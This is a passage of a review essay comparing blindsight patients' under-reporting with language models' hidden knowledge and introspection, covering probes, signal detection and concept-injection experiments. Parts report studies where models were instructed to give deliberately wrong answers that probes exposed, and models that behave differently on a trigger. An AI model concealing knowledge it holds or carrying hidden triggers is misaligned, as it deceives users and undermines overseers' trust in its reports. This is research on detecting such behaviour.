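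Phillips reinterpreted these results as signs of degraded conscious vision. Garric, Caetta and colleagues (2020) replied in *Making sense of blindsense*, agreeing with him that two-answer scales make patients too conservative. They had originally attributed blindsense to a non-visual experience, and they still defended a scale that lets patients report such an experience.

### What the feelings are about

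Brogaard and Gatzia argue that graded scales detect a feeling that something has happened, not visual awareness of the stimulus. They compare GY to a spectator who tells Swedish football fans from Danish ones by their face paint. The spectator infers the fans' nationality from the colours but does not see it. Similarly, GY might have a conscious feeling and infer from it which colour the experimenter had shown him.

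Experiments by Alexander and Cowey in 2010 suggest that GY did something like this. He could tell red from green almost perfectly when a coloured patch appeared suddenly, and said that red gave him a stronger feeling. When the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly, or when he opened his eyes after it had appeared, he could no longer tell the colours apart. He seems to have been comparing how strongly each patch's sudden appearance stood out, without experiencing red or green.

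Brogaard and Gatzia conclude that GY perceived colour unconsciously. But if he chose his answer by the strength of a conscious feeling, his guess did not depend on unconscious information alone. His brain processed the wavelength of the light and produced a feeling that he could compare from trial to trial. This is enough for Phillips to deny that GY guessed correctly without any relevant awareness, although it is debatable whether such a feeling counts as seeing.

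Michel and Lau have a better objection. A feeling that something happened may help a patient distinguish a strong stimulus from a weak one, but not a horizontal line from a vertical one if both produce equally strong feelings. Phillips can explain correct guesses about orientation only if the patient's experience differs between the two orientations. GY said in an interview that he could sometimes tell the orientation of a stimulus, and DB described a feeling that a line pointed one way or the other. These remarks suggest that some of their experiences included orientation, but not that they had such an experience on every trial they got right.

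GY's descriptions also vary. He first described his awareness of movement as a visual experience of a shadow, then called it a feeling and said the shadow had been a metaphor. Later he spoke of "a black shadow moving on a black background" and said this was the best he could do in words. He once suggested scoring his awareness of a faint stimulus as "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this as a sign that GY used "unaware" for several levels of very weak awareness. GY may also have been rating how confident he was that he had felt nothing.

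### Healthy people who miss unexpected objects

Recent research shows that healthy people also under-report what they notice. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, including Phillips, studied people who fail to notice an obvious object because they are concentrating on something else. In the best-known example, viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. The researchers tested more than 25,000 people online and gave each person only one trial in which an unexpected object might appear, because after that people would expect another.

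In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on the left or the right. Afterwards, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of these people chose the correct side when asked where the line had been. In a larger experiment, 204 people were highly confident they had noticed nothing, but as a group they still did better than chance, with a sensitivity equivalent to about 60% correct.

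Nartker and colleagues also asked some people the same question when there had been no extra object. This let them calculate the criterion, which was 0.31, 0.85 and 0.45 in the three experiments that included such trials. People were conservative even in the last two, where the object stayed on the screen for five seconds.

These figures describe groups, because one answer is not enough to measure an individual's sensitivity. A group would score 63.6% if everyone had a weak impression of the line, but also if 27% knew where it was and the rest guessed at random. Some people may have said "no" because they saw the line but did not consider it unusual. The results therefore show that "no" is a poor measure of what a group has perceived, but not that everyone who said it had some awareness of the line.

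These experiments make Phillips's account more plausible, because he need not suppose that only brain damage makes people conservative. But GY's criterion of 1.87 was more than twice the highest value in the experiments. Phillips instead compares GY with healthy people trying to detect briefly shown shapes. These people tended to adopt higher criteria when their sensitivity was lower, and GY's criterion was extreme but not far outside their range.

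### Results that could settle the dispute

Phillips's account better explains why GY's reports change with the question and why, with moving stimuli, one signal can account for both his detection and his guesses. Its main difficulty is that GY's bets followed his accuracy less closely in the blind field than in the sighted field when he was equally accurate in both. That result is easier to explain if his guesses are unconscious, but his occasional remarks about seeing are then harder to explain. Both sides can explain the exclusion errors and the failure of the √2 rule with stationary stimuli.

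An experimenter could test the accounts by showing a patient the same stationary stimulus many times, mixed with blanks. On each trial the patient would guess the stimulus's orientation and rate any experience, including a bare feeling. If the patient guessed well but gave each rating as often to blanks as to stimuli, a high criterion could not explain the result. Even a cautious patient who used only the two lowest ratings should choose the higher one more often when there was a stimulus. The experimenter would need enough trials to detect a small difference.

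Brogaard and Gatzia describe another method, which Peters and Lau used with healthy people in 2015. Each trial has two intervals, only one of which contains a stimulus. The subject guesses the stimulus's orientation in each interval and then bets on one of the guesses. A patient who guessed well but bet at random would apparently be unable to tell a correct answer from a guess about a blank. In healthy people, Peters and Lau found no larger gap between guessing and betting than an ideal observer would show. GY can often tell which of two intervals contained a stimulus, so he could in principle bet well. If he did not use this ability when betting, Michel and Lau would have stronger evidence that it operates without awareness. Phillips could still reply that a person who judges their own accuracy poorly may nonetheless have experienced the stimulus.

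Phillips also predicts that healthy people's criteria will become unstable if researchers degrade their vision in a severe and unfamiliar way, or give them random feedback for long enough, which he thinks might take about 35 hours. If these people broke the √2 rule as GY did, even though they plainly had some experience of the stimuli, the rule's failure would no longer be evidence that GY's vision was unconscious.

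The measurements of criterion, exclusion and betting all come from GY, so tests on other patients are equally important. GY reads the research about himself and knows that scientists value him as someone who sees without awareness, which may affect how he answers. Two other patients, GN and FB, almost always reported seeing stimuli in their blind areas. Phillips estimates their criteria at only 0.3 and 0.4, so GY's reluctance to say "yes" may be unusual among people with the same kind of injury.

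## Answers that language models encode but do not give

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its internal activity distinguishes the right answer from wrong ones. Researchers can study this mismatch more closely in a model than in a patient, because they can record all of the model's activity, change part of it and run the model again.

### How a model answers and how a probe works

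A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer recalculates a token's list using the lists for that token and the ones before it. A token's list after each layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

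The software running the model then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and repeats the process with that token added to the text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Volvo" has a probability of 0.1, and "Buses" has a probability of 0.2 after "Volvo", the answer "Volvo Buses" has a probability of 0.02.

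A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a piece of information from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

- probe score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that converts the total into a score. To train the probe, the experimenter collects hidden states for answers already labelled correct or incorrect, then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

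### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question, and count how often the correct one gets the higher score:

- K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model outputs, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. If an internal score gives a higher K than any external one, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

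Suppose someone asks a model who wrote a certain novel. The author is Anna Reed, and the model's possible answers include two correct wordings and three wrong names.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hale | No | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Anna Reed | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Mary Fox | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Dr Anna Reed | Yes | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| John Lund | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

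Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong names gives six pairs. "Anna Reed" beats two of the wrong names by output probability and "Dr Anna Reed" beats one, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. "Anna Reed" beats all three by probe score and "Dr Anna Reed" beats two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is 0.33/0.5, or 67%. The model would usually answer "Tom Hale", although the probe gives "Anna Reed" the highest score. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "full knowledge" only when K is 1, which would require "Dr Anna Reed" to beat "Tom Hale" by probe score as well.

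K is the same measure as the proportion correct in a two-alternative forced choice, so a high criterion for giving an answer cannot lower it. However, the probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the answer's wording. Few people would write "Dr Anna Reed" in reply to this question, so a model could assign that answer a low probability even if it encoded the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues therefore used three external scores. The first was the probability of the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability that it would say yes. The third score ranked answers best.

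### The 40% gap

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all small models by current standards, on about 1,700 questions about whom a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer was not among the 1,000, they added it.

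The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score did, for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, a relative increase equivalent to going from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. These differences suggest that hidden knowledge is not a fixed feature of language models.

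For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one. This is unlikely to be luck if there were many wrong answers, and the published counts imply more than 200 distinct answers to an average question about a spouse. However, an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts may have a probability of up to about 0.3%, so the model could still produce it on rare occasions.

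One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The table shows some of the scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | "Correct" verdict | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
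| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones, though "Volvo" ranked only narrowly above "BMW Group". Both correct answers repeat a word from the question, so a probe that responded to a simple association between question and answer would have done well here too.

Elsewhere, the probe often missed correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 44.3%. When they added the reference answers that were missing from the 1,000, the probe reached 32.0%.

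### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

A probe trained on enough examples could learn the facts itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. The experimenter gives words arbitrary labels, which the model cannot have represented, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success shows only that it can memorise.

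Gekhman and colleagues instead made sure that the people and things in the training questions did not reappear in the test. They also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, or on the numbers that represent those words before any of the model's layers process them. On new questions, these classifiers scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while the probe scored 64%. All of them scored almost perfectly on their training examples, so a high training score is little evidence that a classifier will do well on new questions.

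The probe therefore had not simply memorised the answers, but it might have learned to recognise typical, well-formed answers rather than correct ones. Its correct training examples were answers the model gave readily, while the incorrect ones came from a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that some internal signals of truth come from the answer alone.

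Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much this can matter. Their probe for whether a conclusion follows from its premises ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs. Without the premises, a probe still did so in 82% of pairs, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. In another task, where models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as a probe, or better. Short names give a probe fewer such clues, and none of those available to the word-based classifiers helped. An experimenter could check for subtler clues by giving the probe each answer with the wrong question.

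It also matters whether the information is specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states generally did as well as probes on the model's own, presumably because some questions are hard for every model. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. Question difficulty cannot explain K, because K compares answers to the same question, but a probe on another model's hidden states might rank those answers just as well.

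Even a signal specific to the model may not indicate whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on a learned association. An association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead a model to the correct answer that he worked there or to the wrong answer that he was born there. In Llama, existing detection methods ranked errors of this kind correctly against true answers in only 48% to 69% of pairs, compared with 86% to 93% for errors that did not rest on such an association.

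Transfer to new questions is better evidence that a probe detects something general. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the guilty knowledge test that Bauer had used with LF. The models followed an instruction to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly. Most had four options. Dingeto recorded the hidden state at the last token of each option. The probe was the average difference between the states for correct and incorrect options, calculated from different questions than the ones used to test it.

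Across eight models, this probe picked out the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. For questions the models could not answer, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, close to chance. In one model, a probe trained on only ten questions reached 82%, and a probe trained on one set of questions worked almost as well on others. A probe can hardly have learned the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions from ten examples, so most of the information must have come from the model. But the models withheld the right answers only because Dingeto told them to, so they resemble Bauer's burglar more than they resemble LF.

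### Probes and skin responses

An observer reads both a probe and a recording of skin conductance, and neither the model nor the patient reports the result. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, as in Bauer's, the experimenter also supplies the right answer. The probe reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed the question with "Volvo Buses" already attached, not while it is generating an answer. The results are therefore evidence that a model can recognise an answer it does not produce, as people often recognise a name they could not recall.

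But Bauer could find LF's largest bodily response without using the correct names, whereas a probe gets its weights from answers the experimenter has labelled. Those weights combine thousands of numbers inside the model in a way that the model itself may never use. Dingeto's results reduce this worry, because a method that found the main pattern of variation among the options, and used labels only to choose between candidate patterns, worked nearly as well as the labelled probe.

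LF's sweating was also his own response, even if involuntary, whereas a probe can score high even when nothing the model does depends on the information. In this respect a probe is more like the brain scans that showed GK's visual cortex responding to a face he did not report seeing.

### A yes/no threshold in a language model

A model's output scores can also contain an answer it does not give, and reading them does not require a trained probe. Villuri and colleagues asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, as half of them did. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" was higher for the valid one in 89% of pairs.

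In signal detection terms, the model had good sensitivity but an extreme criterion. GY's criterion favoured "no", while this model's favoured "yes". Villuri and colleagues put the sensitivity of its output scores at d′ = 1.72. The formulas for the equal-variance model then predict:

- correct in forced choice = Φ(1.72/√2), or 89%
- correct in a yes/no test with the best criterion = Φ(1.72/2), or 81%

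The 89% matches the measured ranking. When Villuri and colleagues moved the criterion by a single number fitted on other problems, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because they moved the criterion to about the middle.

The probe ranked 96% of pairs correctly in this model, so it recovered slightly more information than the output scores contained. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked 98.9% correctly and the output scores 98.0%. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge on this task was already in the output scores, which fell on the wrong side of a threshold.

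A threshold cannot explain the 40% gap in the same way, because moving it does not change which of two answers scores higher. But Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tested only three, all fixed formulas, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of a model that always makes the same prediction, even though its second-highest score reveals the right answer exactly. A fairer comparison would also train a classifier on the output scores. If that classifier matched the probe, the information would be unreported but not hidden inside the model.

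### Whether the model uses the information

Experimenters test whether a model uses information by changing the part of a hidden state that encodes it and then running the remaining layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained to predict moves in a board game. A probe could reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's hidden states. When experimenters altered the represented position, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the altered position, so it must have been using that information to choose moves.

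In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, one of the models Gekhman and colleagues had tested. They told the model to answer "true" or "false" deceptively, then used a second network to break its hidden states into 16,384 features. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

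They then removed small groups of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Much of the activity this probe used therefore had little effect on the answers, though more than random activity did. Removing the shared features mostly changed "true" to "false" regardless of which was correct, so it did not make the model honest.

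Information can also affect a model's answer at some layers but not others. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked models which continent a country is in. In one model, they could read which country the question named from early layers, but changing this part of the hidden state detectably affected the answer only in later layers. By contrast, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, swapping some hidden states changed the count even though a probe could read little about the count from them. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

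Dingeto tested the recognition probe by adding its direction to the hidden states for a wrong option. Gemma-2-9B then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% when Dingeto added random directions of the same size. Activity along the probe's direction can therefore affect the model's choice. Removing the direction did not clearly show that the model depends on it, so the model may normally choose its answers by some other means.

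Gekhman and colleagues did not change hidden states in this way. When they used the probe to pick better answers, they, rather than the model, were using the information. The best sign that the models use some of this information themselves is that their "correct" verdicts ranked answers better than their probabilities of producing those answers did. But by the researchers' own measure, any information that only the probe could read did not show up in the outputs they examined.

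### Answers that appear under other conditions

A model may also fail to give an answer it encodes because the question does not elicit it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, with different wordings and in both directions, such as who played at a certain club and where a certain band played.

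The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. It led to the right answer for at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so most of the gain probably came from better recall rather than from working the answer out. Models also did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce an answer, but generally not when they could choose from a list.

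Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may recall seemingly hidden knowledge only in the right context. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a later study led by one of those colleagues, Gekhman, supports this. It found that reasoning produced correct answers that were practically unreachable without it, partly because recalling related facts made the right one easier to recall. Similarly, seeing a face he did not recognise helped PH respond to a related name.

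Training can make recall more reliable too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers made those answers its usual ones, without teaching it new facts. But the method works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer, so it would be little help with answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts.

The models in the 2025 experiment had to reply with the answer alone. An experimenter could repeat the questions they had never answered correctly and let them reason first. If they then did better on the questions where the probe had ranked the right answer first than on the others, the probe would have identified facts that the models can use when allowed to reason. If they did no better on those questions, there would still be no evidence that the models use the information the probe detects.

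## Language models' reports on their internal states

Researchers treat a patient's denial as evidence because they assume it depends, at least partly, on what the patient experienced. A language model can also say that it did or didn't notice something, but it may only be imitating how people talk about their minds. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that training text includes demonstrations of introspection, which give a model "a playbook" for seeming introspective. Researchers test whether a model's answers depend on its internal states by changing its internal activity in a known way and checking whether the answers change to match.

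### Concept injection

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first published Lindsey's study in October 2025. Its main test, concept injection, has four steps:

1. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records the hidden state just before the reply. Subtracting the average hidden state for many other words leaves a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread.
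2. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. The experimenter adds v, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states at one layer, so that each hidden state h becomes h + αv. The text the model reads stays the same.
4. The experimenter asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

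A trial counted as a success only if the model's reply was coherent, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", and it could then infer from its own text that something was odd. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

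Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false reports of an injection in 100 trials without one.

The 20% would mean little without the second figure. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Before that training, the model said "yes" on about 40% of trials with an injection, a higher rate than Opus 4.1's, but it also said "yes" on 42% of trials without one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred.

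After the usual correction for a false-alarm rate of zero, Opus 4.1's results correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 1.7. The criterion is close to the 1.87 measured in GY's yes/no test. These estimates are rough, partly because a trial counted as a hit only if the model also identified the right concept. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 blank trials, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would do the same about one time in 20, and with the same hit rate its d′ would be only about 1.0.

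An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often. In small open models, however, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect at all 40 combinations of layer and strength they tried.

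Another control is to inject a random pattern. In Opus 4.1, random patterns had no effect until they were about four times as strong as a typical concept injection, and even then the model claimed to detect something on only 9 of 100 trials, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. But two patterns of the same size can disrupt the model by different amounts, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

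### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on up to 54% of trials with a coherent reply, but it identified the concept on at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

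When the models named the wrong concept, their most common answer was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the concept would make related mistakes, whereas these models gave common, concrete words. However, their grader counted related guesses as correct, so the remaining errors were bound to look unrelated. Correct answers were rare even with this lenient grading, which is stronger evidence that the models lacked access to the concept.

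Two further experiments support their view that models notice a change without knowing its content. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With an injection at layer 35, correct guesses first appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong ones after about 12. Qwen seems to report that something is unusual and then guess, while the continuing injection gradually pushes it towards the right word.

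In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that some information about the concept can remain after the injection ends. They injected one of nine concepts while a smaller Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped injecting it and asked the model to pick the concept from a list. At a late layer, the model's activity favoured the right answer almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave a concept more probable without the model recognising that anyone injected it.

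The first version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper also claimed that models have direct access to such changes, rather than inferring them. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen and asked it about injections either in itself or in another model whose conversation it read. At some layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in the other model. But the prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections about as rarely. With a short prompt about another model, it reported them more often, though often still less than in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore lost confidence in their claim, and the experiments don't show whether the detection is direct.

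The researchers also asked absurd questions during an injection. At one setting, Qwen reported on 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting an injected thought more often than either of these, so a tendency to agree does not explain all its reports. But these false alarms occur only when the researchers have disturbed the model, so ordinary blank trials miss them.

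### Telling an injection from an odd prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may detect anything unusual, whether in their internal activity or in the text. To test this, they added trials without an injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

When the only answers were "injected thought" and "no intervention", Llama 3.1 70B detected many injections and rarely gave false alarms on ordinary trials. But it also labeled the unusual prompts as injections. When the researchers added "altered text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injected thought". Gemma 3 27B had also passed the two-answer test, but with three answers it mostly chose "no intervention".

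These models evidently could not tell where the disturbance came from. They may still have detected something internal, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's hidden states, perhaps in much the same way as an injection. Similarly, a person with ringing in the ears may wonder whether the sound comes from outside, but still hears it. Gemma's switch to "no intervention" suggests that the choice of answers affected the results.

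Singh and colleagues also re-examined a "biofeedback" test, in which a model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own hidden states and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Ji-An and colleagues had taken success on this test as evidence that models monitor their own activity. In one version, the labels came from a probe trained to distinguish ethical from unethical actions. A model could therefore succeed by judging whether the action in each sentence was ethical, without monitoring its own hidden states.

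Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe. The new labels still depended on the model's hidden states but no longer had anything to do with ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. In another version, which did not use ethics labels, a classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the model did. The original successes are therefore not good evidence of self-monitoring, but the failure with shuffled labels is not strong evidence against it, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples.

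Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, through internal processing rather than text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own and base the report on that representation, rather than just having an impulse to say a word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

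Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process whose subject is the model's other computations. They point out that a model also uses its hidden states when it classifies a review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the model detects a change in its own activity and meets Lindsey's requirements.

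### What a denial shows

A model may deny an injection that its hidden states clearly reflect. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen almost always answered "no", whether or not there had been an injection. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts hidden states at intermediate layers into probabilities for the next word. By about layer 60 of 64, "yes" was much more probable after an injection than without one, but the difference shrank sharply in the last few layers.

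When they gave it a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, Qwen answered "yes" far more often after an injection and only slightly more often without one. Macar and colleagues got a similar improvement in Gemma by weakening its trained tendency to refuse requests, which they suspected also led it to deny having internal states. The table shows both results, with sensitivities calculated under the equal-variance model.

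| Model | Condition | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Normal | 10.8% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tendency to refuse weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Question alone | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | With the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |

A change of criterion could explain Gemma's results but not Qwen's. If Gemma's d′ was 1.8 all along, a criterion strict enough to produce 10.8% hits would produce false alarms on only about 0.1% of blank trials, which is hard to distinguish from none. With a d′ of 2.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, Qwen should have detected about 23% of the injections, but it detected only 0.3%. The document must have changed how much of the information in Qwen's earlier layers reached its answer.

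The document may not have worked by informing the model. Qwen did just as well with a vaguer question and meaningless filler text, and the same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma produces its answer about whether there was an injection. Some of its internal features promote "no" by default, and others suppress those features in response to an injection. If the suppression is too weak, Gemma answers "no" even though some of its features have responded to the injection.

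Zou and colleagues found a similar division in three small models. In each trial, they changed the hidden state of one of ten words, or of none, and asked the model for the changed word's position or "none". Across several ways of labelling the positions, Gemma 3 12B gave the right position 66% of the time and answered "none" on 88% of unchanged trials. One group of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, affected whether the model reported a change, and another affected which position it gave. When the researchers reset the first group to its values from an unchanged run, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group was still supplying the changed word's position.

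A model can also carry this kind of information before it has learned to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences, then asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe located the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, before the model was trained as a chatbot, its answers were correct 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer.

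A probe found the right sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance therefore leaves traces simply because of how these networks pass information along. A model that learns to report such traces need not have any wider access to its own workings.

The wording of the test also matters. Before any chatbot training, OLMo 3 could identify which sentence had changed. Macar and colleagues found that a closely related model could not reliably answer a yes/no question about injections until it had been trained to favour some replies over others. Their injections were different, so the comparison is loose, but choosing a sentence does not require a criterion for answering "yes".

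A language model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that language models do not mention injected pain states, but a model might fail to mention one because of its training or because it has no access to it. A "yes" is stronger evidence if the model rarely says "yes" on trials with no injection or to absurd questions under the same injection. Even then, it is evidence only that something changed, not that the details the model adds are correct.

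### Describing behaviour learned in training

Models can also describe lasting tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 instead of a certain $50. The questions avoided words like "risk". When the researchers later asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained on cautious choices always answered "cautious". Neither version had examples of its choices in its prompt, so it could not have inferred the description from them.

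The training might simply have made the model more likely to talk about risk-taking, whoever the question was about. The model also described a user's friend Lucy as fairly risk-seeking, though less so than itself, which is some evidence of this. Betley and colleagues then added training questions about six other people, with the answers GPT-4o would normally give. The model still described itself as risk-seeking but no longer described other people that way, even those who had not appeared in training.

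The model can therefore connect a learned tendency with itself, at least after training that distinguishes it from other people. But this doesn't show that it described the tendency by examining it. The same training could have changed both its choices and its descriptions, without either depending on the other. Some models that behaved differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt could sometimes recognise that they had such a trigger, but could not give an example of it.

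### Acting on confidence

Experimenters can avoid self-descriptions by testing whether a model acts on what it knows. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea from research on animals. In its Delegate Game, a model is given a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has been shown. The team's goal is to get as many right answers as possible, so the model should delegate questions it is likely to get wrong. Like GY's bets, its choices can reveal something about its confidence without anyone asking it about awareness.

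Ackerman measured how closely each model's choices correlated with whether it had previously answered the same questions correctly, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. For some models, Ackerman could also measure uncertainty more directly, by how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible answers. This measure correlated with the models' choices at up to nearly 0.5. But visible signs of difficulty, together with the model's guess about how many people would know the answer, often predicted its choices as well or better.

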